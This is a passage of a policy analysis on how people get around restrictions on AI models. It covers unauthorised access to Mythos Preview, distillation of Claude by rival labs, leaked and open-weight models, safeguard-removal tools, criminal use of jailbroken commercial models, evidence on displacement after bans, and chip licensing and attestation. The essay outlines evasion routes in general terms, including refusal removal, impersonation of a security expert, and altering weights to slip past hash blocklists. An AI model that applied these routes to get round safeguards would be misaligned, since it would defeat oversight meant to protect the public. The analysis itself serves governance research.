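Small groups of vetted customers are harder to infiltrate, but it has reportedly happened. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) cited documents and an unnamed source in reporting that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Mythos Preview. They reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected companies.

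Fortune (2026) adds that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location using information from an earlier data leak. The group still had access when the story appeared. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says the group had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

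If the report is right, the group got in through a supplier, so it did not have to get past Anthropic's vetting. Each organisation that joins a scheme such as Project Glasswing brings its own staff, contractors and passwords. But the intruders did not have the model's weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access once it discovered the intrusion.

### Training a rival on the answers

Companies often use distillation, or training one model on another's answers, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also use it to acquire abilities without doing all the research behind them.

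Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had done this to Claude, in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

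The average is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a reviewer looking at one account might see nothing wrong. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

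Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports American limits on chip exports to China, which it defends at length in its post. Its evidence about who ran the accounts is fairly specific. It says it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to Just Security. Anthropic's claim that the rivals' progress depended "in significant part" on American models is weaker, because the post doesn't measure how much any rival model improved.

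Distillation also copies the original model only in part. The rival learns to imitate the kinds of answer it has collected, so it may learn little about subjects on which the original refused to help. None of the three campaigns targeted hacking, but an AI agent needs to write code and use tools to break into computers, so copying those skills could help a rival's model do it.

Few criminals could use this route, since it requires a team and the computing power to train a large model. But if the developer publishes the resulting model, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have done with theirs, others can use it too. Anthropic can ban the accounts and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training, but it can't retrieve the answers its rivals have already saved.

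### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA language model to researchers who applied and passed its vetting. About a week later, someone posted the weights online. After that, anyone could download the full model and only had to pay for a computer to run it.

Meta openly released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, that July, so the leak came shortly before the company chose to do something similar. A leak of a model such as Mythos would be more serious, because its developer has no plan to publish it and the thief would get the version without the cybersecurity safeguards. The thief would have to break into the developer's servers or get help from an insider.

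### How far behind are open-weight models?

The easiest substitute is an open-weight model, one that somebody has published on purpose. The US review framework would not cover these models. They are weaker than the best hosted models, and researchers usually express the difference as a lag, the time since the best hosted models were at the same level.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short hacking tasks, the model matched hosted models released four months earlier, and on simulated company networks it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. NIST reported similar results from American government tests, in which GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus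 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

The most recent estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of 16 October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Epoch AI also found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. The true lag may be longer, because developers can train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of about four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

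An average lag doesn't predict how long open-weight models will take to gain a particular ability. UK AISI warns that its results don't show whether they will soon repeat the large jump in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well below the most recent hosted models in hacking skill.

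But an open-weight model can be dangerous without matching Mythos. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, so an attacker with the same model could have exploited the flaws before users were protected.

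These models are also cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with the hosted models it compared them to. Refusals hardly slowed the institute's testers, and NIST found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks, so a user who wants to hack may not need to remove any safeguards. The strongest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, but anyone can rent a suitable server. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a good home graphics card reached the level of the best hosted models within a year.

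### Models with their refusals removed

Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse some requests, and other people publish altered copies that don't refuse. Thousands of these copies exist, though published counts differ because they measure different things.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. An AI model sorted the search results in a single pass and nobody checked the results by hand, so the exact numbers may be off. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024.

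*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 "uncensored" models, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. The count includes models that never had safeguards. The most popular one, with over 19 million downloads, was an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral. Developers use it as a starting point for their own products, so its downloads are very weak evidence of demand for answers that safeguards would block.

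Removing the safeguards used to take some expertise. In November 2025 a free tool automated the job, and the number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to 338, according to 10a Labs. A Financial Times journalist testing the tool removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware, according to the law firm Akerman. The tool's creator reports that people have used it to make over 3,500 models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. The 13 million is a better sign of interest than Mistral's 19 million, but one person can download a model many times, and some people just want a chatbot that will write erotica or stop lecturing them.

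10a Labs also examined 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended these models. It classed 411 as explicitly malicious, meaning that their authors designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could have harmless or harmful uses, and the largest group of programs was general chatbots. Users who don't want to install anything can pay for a hosted version, and one company charges $0.20 per million input tokens for an uncensored model.

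Most altered models are weak by current standards. About 41% of those that 10a Labs found were small enough to run on a laptop. Removing a model's refusals doesn't add knowledge, so a small model that no longer refuses to design a computer worm may still do it badly.

Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, which suggests that Hugging Face could slow their spread by acting against a few busy accounts. One of the three has since disappeared from the site along with its models, but copies of them remain elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified had also spread to other hosting sites.

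### Compared with breaking into an iPad

The table sets each route beside its nearest equivalent on the iPad.

| Route | What the user gets | Can the provider close it? | Nearest iPad equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt jailbreak | Forbidden answers until the provider notices | Yes, for everyone at once | A kernel flaw that Apple can repair |
| Stolen, shared or false account | The account holder's level of access | Yes, one account at a time | A misused company certificate |
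| Distillation | A rival model with some of the same abilities | Only before the rival has collected the answers | None |
| Leaked weights | The whole model | No | A Boot ROM flaw such as checkm8 |
| Open-weight model, altered or not | A whole model, usually some months behind | No | A Boot ROM flaw such as checkm8 |

Providers of hosted models are in a stronger position than Apple, because their users can't refuse a software fix as an iPad owner can. A developer that publishes a model's weights is in a weaker position than Apple was with checkm8, an exploit that affected only certain chips and had to be used on each device separately. One person can remove a model's refusals and share the result with millions of people. The iPads affected by checkm8 will also wear out, while copies of the model will run on future computers.

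Apple fixed the checkm8 flaw in its next chips, and an AI developer that has released one model's weights can similarly keep its next model on its own servers. The released weights will not gain the new model's abilities, although people can do more with them using better tools.

### What criminals use

Criminals and government hackers mostly ask AI for the same things as everyone else. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which investigates attacks and sees misuse of Google's Gemini models, reported in May 2026 that research and troubleshooting were their most common uses. But one group posed as a security expert to get Gemini to help look for flaws in routers. Others wrote Android malware that sent Gemini a description of what was on the victim's screen and followed Gemini's instructions.

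The provider of a hosted model has a way to stop malware that depends on it. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the Android malware. But the operators had built in a way to supply new Gemini keys to infected phones, so closing one account might not have been enough.

The same report describes criminals who had a "zero-day" attack, which exploits a flaw unknown to the software's maker. It is the first such attack Google has found that it believes criminals developed with AI. They planned to use it on a large scale, and Google may have prevented this by warning the maker. Google is confident that they used an AI model and doubts that it was Gemini, but it doesn't name the model, so the case doesn't show whether serious criminals use hosted or downloaded models.

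Most other reports from around that time found a preference for commercial services:

- Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* concluded that at the end of 2025 the underground market was still exploiting commercial platforms, despite sellers' claims to have uncensored models of their own.
- In February Google gave an example called Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as an independent model although it ran on jailbroken commercial ones.
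- Check Point Research (2026) found growing investment in models that criminals run themselves, but little practical use, because those models still performed worse.
- ReliaQuest, which reviewed dark-web forums, found that most criminals were manipulating existing commercial models or switching to uncensored open-weight ones, since building their own would be slower and more expensive.

Rapid7 (2026) likewise describes most criminal AI services as repackaged commercial models or adapted open-weight ones. A buyer who thinks he has avoided the AI companies may still be sending his prompts to one of them, and that company can read the prompts and cut him off.

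Flashpoint, another security company, disagrees about the trend. It reports that in the first half of 2026 criminals were systematically developing malicious models or ways around the limits of commercial ones, and that they now produce most of their malicious code and phishing messages privately on their own systems.

Flashpoint could be right without contradicting all of the evidence above, because providers see only what happens on their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which involved Claude. A criminal who switched to a downloaded model would no longer appear in such a report, and the provider might mistake this for success. Forum reviews avoid that bias, but they miss people careful enough not to discuss their methods.

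The evidence that criminals prefer commercial models is also getting old. Check Point's finding dates from January and February, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Criminals stayed with commercial models largely because the alternatives were worse, and the best alternatives have improved a great deal since.

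## Does closing one channel reduce misuse or move it?

Closing a channel usually prevents some misuse and moves some elsewhere. How much moves depends on how badly the blocked people want what they were refused and how good their alternatives are. Studies of ordinary crime found that it moved less often than people tend to assume. The results are more mixed online, where moving may take only a few clicks.

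### Evidence from ordinary crime

If a town fits better locks on one housing estate, burglars may move to the next estate, which is called displacement. But burglary may also decrease on the next estate, perhaps because burglars don't know which houses have the new locks or stop visiting the area. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the setting of a crime, for example with locks or lighting, instead of trying to change the people who commit it. They found displacement in 26% of the 574 observations that could show whether crime had moved, and diffusion of benefits in 27%. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

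According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" either effect, and these percentages are only a general guide. Each evaluation supplied between five and six observations on average, so the 574 observations are not all independent. An evaluation that checks only the neighbouring streets will also miss a burglar who has switched to online fraud. But *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a later review of measures covering larger areas, included 43 studies and also found that displacement was uncommon.

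This is good evidence that blocked activity doesn't always move elsewhere in full. The 26% figure can't be applied to AI, though, because a burglar has to travel to a new neighbourhood, learn its layout and risk being noticed there, while someone refused by a chatbot can open another one in a new browser tab.

### Working out the reduction

Suppose a gate blocks a share *b* of the people who would misuse a model, a share *m* of those blocked try elsewhere, and a share *s* of those who try succeed. Then a share *ms* of the blocked people still misuse a model, so misuse falls by *b*(1 − *ms*).

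The table applies this to 1,000 would-be misusers and a gate that blocks 90% of them. The inputs are invented.

| | Casual users (*m* = 0.3, *s* = 0.5) | Determined users (*m* = 0.9, *s* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the gate | 900 | 900 |
| Try elsewhere | 270 | 810 |
| Succeed elsewhere | 135 | 729 |
| Never blocked | 100 | 100 |
| Remaining misusers | 235 | 829 |
| Fall in misuse | 76.5% | 17.1% |

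The same gate is more than four times as effective against casual users. Improving it would hardly help against determined users, because even a gate that blocked all of them would reduce misuse by only 19%. If other providers tightened their safeguards and halved determined users' chance of success elsewhere, to 0.45, the original gate would reduce misuse by about 54%.

A gatekeeper can measure *b* on its own system. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test in which the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 hacking tasks for customers without special clearance. But *m* and *s* depend on what people do after they leave, which the gatekeeper usually can't see. The formula also leaves out diffusion and how much harm each misuser does.

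### Whom the gate protects

Most iPad owners want Apple to block harmful apps. When App Review rejects an app that steals passwords, they have no reason to look for it elsewhere. The app's author has a reason to try another channel, but still has to find a way to reach people who get all their apps from Apple.

When an AI model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the person asking knows what it refused, still wants it and can look for it elsewhere, so *m* is likely to be much higher than for iPad owners.

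Apple, too, has users who want software its gate is meant to block, such as jailbreakers and people who use nudify apps. But even if the closed store makes most iPad owners safer, that is poor evidence that an AI gate will stop people who are trying to get past it.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Before Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, uploads of them were growing quickly. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that users added almost 2,400 such models in December 2024 alone. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 targeted identifiable women. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual pornography, at least for a time.

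Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. It had given uploaders short notice, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save copies. They re-uploaded over 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face under names like "Test model", so a search there for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website matched each model's old name to its new location.

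The reporter could therefore trace about a tenth of the deleted models to Hugging Face, and there may have been more copies elsewhere. Someone who used to browse Civitai casually would now have to know that the archive existed, but anyone who did know needed only one extra search. One volunteer can archive a model for everyone, so even if most uploaders give up, the people who used their models may lose very little.

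*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied what people shared on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Of the pornographic models, 98.7% came through one archive site. The original host had deleted 63% of the models shared through that site at least once, yet people could still download them. The researchers started from links that people were sharing, so they would not have seen models that had disappeared, and the 63% figure does not show what share of deleted models survive.

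In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied a wider sample of 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for uses the hosting sites prohibit or restrict. About 12% were still available after their original host had banned them. Many models moved to the archive CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules and weeks before it banned models of real people. Only 935 of the sampled models advertised a real person's likeness, so the 12% are mostly models for making other sexual material or copying protected characters or styles.

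Some activity may also have moved to 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in posts there about models and tools in July and August 2025, about two months after the ban, and suggests displacement as a possible cause. Many people asked others to make fake images for them, but few got any. If that is typical, *s* is low for people who can't make the images themselves. But the paper's figures on requests start in June 2025, after the ban, so they don't show whether requests succeeded more often before it.

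The ban probably put off some casual users but did much less to stop those who knew where to ask. None of these studies counted how many people made such images before and after the ban, so the overall change in misuse is unknown.

### The closure of Mr. Deepfakes

Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest websites for deepfake pornography, closed on 5 May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

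Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the vote and the closure as one event because the two were too close together to separate. They followed three other sites until the end of September 2025, and left two of them unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. To estimate what would have happened without the event, they used a synthetic control, which combined other pornography sections of each site into a mix whose activity before the event matched that of the deepfake section.

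| Site | What the researchers counted | Average weekly difference from the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Website A | Posts in the deepfake section | +737 |
| Website A | Newly active contributors there | +111 |
| Website B | Posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 |
| Website B | Newly active contributors of those posts | +11 |
| Website B | Posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 (not significant) |
| Website B | Posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 (not significant) |
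| 4chan | Posts on a board for adult requests | +3,294 |

The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, and 86% asked for fake sexual images of someone, often the poster's girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate. The study did not measure whether the images became more harmful or how many people viewed them.

The event clearly did not suppress deepfake activity on these sites, but whether it caused the increase is less clear. Mr. Deepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, an average of 134 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that weekly average, so even if every Mr. Deepfakes user had moved there, they would explain only a small part of the rise, unless Mr. Deepfakes had become much busier towards the end. Activity on Website A also began to rise in March, before the vote. Better AI tools could explain some of the growth, since they would increase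 activity in deepfake sections but not in the ordinary pornography sections used for comparison.

Mr. Deepfakes may itself have resulted from displacement, since it opened a week after Reddit, a large discussion site, banned its deepfakes community in 2018.

### Communities that moved after a ban

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) followed two banned Reddit communities to new websites. r/The_Donald was for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels was for men who blamed women for their lack of sexual relationships. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but users from r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation.

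Other studies have found a similar pattern. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) studied people who moved to Voat, a site like Reddit with looser rules. Members of a banned conspiracy community who left Reddit completely became much more toxic, but the effect was weaker for members of a banned hate-speech community. *The Great Ban* (2024) cites research showing that after Twitter removed several toxic influencers, their supporters became less active and less toxic overall, though a minority became much more active and toxic.

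People already using the new site can suffer too. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) examined four waves of Reddit bans and found that toxicity doubled in Voat's general communities. The newcomers changed these communities even though, in most months, fewer than 5% of them gained a central position there.

A group sometimes stays together after one of its channels is closed. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) studied Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment. After an internet provider blocked the forum's traffic in August 2022, activity moved to Telegram, a messaging app, and to web addresses the forum had abandoned. Telegram was occasionally busier than the forum. Little of the activity moved to a rival forum.

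These studies probably overestimate what closing a channel would achieve against AI misuse. A forum becomes less useful when its members scatter because there are fewer people to talk to, but a downloaded model works just as well for one person as for a million. Deepfake sites are more like forums, because people use them to trade images and ask for help.

### When a single success matters

A gate that cut misuse by 76.5% would be a great success against nudified pictures, even though it wouldn't stop everyone, because each person who gives up may spare somebody from abuse.

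With help on a weapon that could kill thousands, the main question is whether anyone gets it. If ten people want that help, and each independently has the casual users' 23.5% chance of getting it despite the gate, the chance that at least one succeeds is 93%. If only one person wants it, the chance is 23.5%. A gate that mostly works is therefore very valuable when few people are trying, but its value falls sharply as that number grows.

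People who plan attacks on that scale are also likely to be determined. If the figures for determined users apply, even a lone attacker would get the help 83% of the time. To succeed, the attacker would still need materials, practical skill and a way to avoid the police. But a large fall in total misuse shouldn't reassure a gatekeeper if the people who gave up were never likely to carry out an attack.

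### Buying time for repairs

A gate that attackers will eventually get past can still prevent harm if defenders use the delay. Software developers can use it to fix flaws, and each fix protects everyone who installs it, whichever model an attacker uses. A few extra months do much less for someone whose photos are already online, because there is no comparable fix.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) made this argument in April, when the company gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview before similar abilities became widespread. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. That forecast roughly matches the estimated lag of six to seven months for open-weight models in cybersecurity.

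Companies that could repair their own software seem to have used the time well. In its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. By October, according to The Hacker News, Anthropic had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from its partners between April and July. Anthropic called this an undercount because only some partners had answered its survey. But some of the verified flaws may not have been repaired, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German news analysis, points out that outsiders cannot see what partners quietly fix in their own products.

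Progress has been much slower on the open-source part of the work, which outsiders can follow on Anthropic's public dashboard. As of 2 November, the dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of fixes for 629.

Even if maintainers made all those repairs after the April launch, they averaged about 21 a week. At that rate, they would need around four years to deal with the other 4,458 reports. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic doesn't learn of every repair and some of the 3,225 reports it sent without an independent check will be false alarms. But until users install a repair, the published fix can help attackers find the flaw, as when GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks.

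The main shortage is of people. In its May update, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the numbers. He noted that maintainers had patched "almost none" of the flaws and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust results it would not publish in detail.

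Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is even more critical. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 442 published flaws that he could attribute to Anthropic, and knew of attackers using only two of them. He also reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it. He found only 217 repairs in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, fewer than the dashboard total. KIberblick compared his claims with Anthropic's figures and concluded that some of the criticism was justified and some rested on a misreading.

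Garrity takes the two exploited flaws as a sign that the rest are of little use to attackers. That may be right, but the result would be the same if the head start had worked and defenders had repaired the flaws before attackers found them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many of the flaws attackers could have found and used without the delay.

Some repairs also didn't depend on withholding Mythos Preview from the public. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this patching went faster than the open-source work mainly because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually rely on volunteers.

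Those volunteers may soon have less time to fix flaws. Anthropic's usual policy is to wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company plans to wait 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027. A shorter deadline may speed up some repairs, but if maintainers miss it, attackers will learn about flaws that users can't yet fix.

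At the launch, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model to Project Glasswing and other participants, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Finding flaws is now much easier than fixing them, so spending more of that money on maintainers would probably get more flaws fixed during each month of delay.

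## Could AI chips be made to run only approved models?

Chipmakers could probably build AI chips that stop working without a current licence, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, already has a tool that estimates where its chips are. Chips that run only approved models would be much harder to build because they would have to identify the model. Researchers would also need permission for each new model. Most proposals therefore aim to control large amounts of computing power instead.

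### What today's chips check

An iPad can refuse unapproved programs because Apple designs its chip, writes its operating system and controls the keys that sign its software. The chips in AI data centres, usually called GPUs (graphics processing units), have no comparable check on models. A GPU may check its own firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip, but it then runs whatever model weights its owner loads. It multiplies those weights as ordinary numbers, just as it would the numbers in a weather forecast.

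The iPad has no rule about models either, since its signature check doesn't cover weights that a user downloads into an approved app.

The best-known proposal for locks on AI chips is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS points to the iPhone, whose chip already blocks unauthorised apps, and argues that AI chips have many of the same components. CNAS mainly wanted to enforce US limits on selling advanced chips to China. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), nobody could tell at the time where a chip was or who owned it after export.

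### Chips that need a licence

CNAS proposes to put a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. It would work roughly like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer, or a regulator, signs a licence that is valid for one chip and a limited time.
2. The module checks the licence and confirms that the chip has genuine, up-to-date firmware.
3. If either check fails, the module stops the chip from operating.
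4. The owner has to get a new licence before the old one runs out.

The regulator could disable a smuggled chip just by not renewing its licence. Owners couldn't put off security updates the way iPad jailbreakers do, because the module would reject old firmware.

A licence could also cover a fixed amount of work instead of a period of time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an analysis by the research institute RAND noting that Nvidia's H100 chip already counts the calculations it performs. With some extra circuitry, the chip could stop at a maximum set by its licence. A licence for 30 days of work at full speed would last 60 days at half speed.

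If a single module checks for authorisation, an attacker only has to defeat that module. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks for authorisation independently. This would protect only future chips, because nobody can add the blocks to a finished chip.

### Chips that prove what they are running

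In remote attestation, a chip proves to an outsider what software it is running. The proof comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the software and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the protected area. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the expected software.

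According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a chip could report only the size of a job or the hours it ran, so the owner wouldn't have to hand over the model or its data. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose a more general design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, where it can monitor every instruction and all the data going in and out.

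*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes inspecting chips after they have been used instead. The chip's firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer keeps records of each training run. An inspector retrieves some snapshots and checks whether the records account for them. Governments also track chip sales to stop anyone from secretly collecting enough chips for a large run. Unlike App Review, this method catches violations after they happen, so it depends on the threat of punishment.

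### Chips that report their location

A server can estimate a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers over fibre within one millisecond can be at most 100 km away. A slow answer proves much less, because the owner could have delayed it. The chip also has to sign its reply, or a different chip could answer in its place.

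The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks on chips, says they can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and need only a software update. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian state next to it. Location checks also don't show who is using a chip, since a customer in China can rent one in Malaysia over the internet.

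Location checks are the closest of these ideas to becoming law. The US Chip Security Act, which members of the House of Representatives introduced in May 2025, would apply to advanced AI chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of verifying whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose location signals, on-site audits or another method.

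Congress had not passed the act by 4 December 2026, but was close to doing so. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, and that the last senator whose approval they needed had given it the day before. The bill's final text was due within days, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

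The act would not make chips stop working. According to the Action Fund, its text forbids reading it as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, told Reuters before the bill appeared that he also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. He now plans a separate bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

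The chip industry's trade association opposed the act in March 2026, calling its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia representatives told him in private that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this, but its later actions support his account. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence tool.

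The tool uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and researchers at Georgetown University say such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best (Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026)).

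### Which of these would control models?

Only attestation could distinguish between models while they are running, and only if the protected area covered the weights as well as the software.

| Mechanism | What it controls or reveals | Can it distinguish between models? |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable licence | Whether a chip works at all | No |
| Cap on calculations | How much work a chip does before it needs a new licence | No |
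| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | No |
| Saved snapshots of weights | Whether a large training run broke the rules | Only later, during an inspection |
| Attestation | What software, and possibly what weights, a chip is running | Yes, if nobody has stolen the chip's key |

A cap applies equally to a hacking model and a climate simulation. It also has to work across chips, because 1,000 chips that each stay below their own limit can together complete a very large training run.

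### One changed weight

Suppose a regulator bans a dangerous open-weight model and puts its hash on a blocklist that every chip checks. An owner changes one of the model's 100 billion weights from 0.5132 to 0.5133. The model's answers stay practically the same, but its hash is completely different, so the chip runs it. A short program could make a new version every few seconds, so the regulator could never list them all.

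The regulator could instead have chips look for weights that resemble the banned ones. That would catch a model with a single change, but not one that had been rearranged. The owner can reorder the calculating units within a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, without changing any of the model's answers. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and large models have thousands of units in a layer. Better comparison software might detect the reordering, but the owner could then retrain the model slightly or compress it. The regulator would have to decide how different a model must be before it counts as a new one. Large models also run on several chips, so each chip would hold only some of the weights.

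An allowlist avoids this problem. If a chip runs only weights with a valid signature, it won't run a model with even one changed weight, just as an iPad won't run an altered app. People have removed the refusals from thousands of open models, and such a chip would block all of them without anyone having to find them first.

An allowlist would burden everyone who makes a new model. A student who retrains a small model to sort medical notes would have to send it to the regulator, and send it again after each improvement. The contractor that tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards spent about 74 hours on them. If a regulator spent that long on each of 1,000 new models a month, it would need over 460 full-time testers, almost as many as the number of people Apple has said review apps for its whole store. A quicker check would take less of the testers' time, but could miss the dangerous abilities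 the allowlist is meant to keep out.

Training is a further difficulty because it changes the weights after every batch of examples. A run of 100,000 steps produces 100,000 versions of the model, none of them signed. Each step begins by running the model on some examples, so a chip that allows training must run unapproved weights. Anyone with such a chip could therefore use it to run a forbidden model.

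A regulator could let approved laboratories sign their own models, as Apple lets developers sign apps for testing, and cancel the certificate of any laboratory that misused it. This would make research much easier, but the chip would check who made a model, not whether it was safe. A laboratory could also misuse its certificate, as Facebook did with the one Apple had issued it for apps used by Facebook staff.

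### Chips in other people's hands

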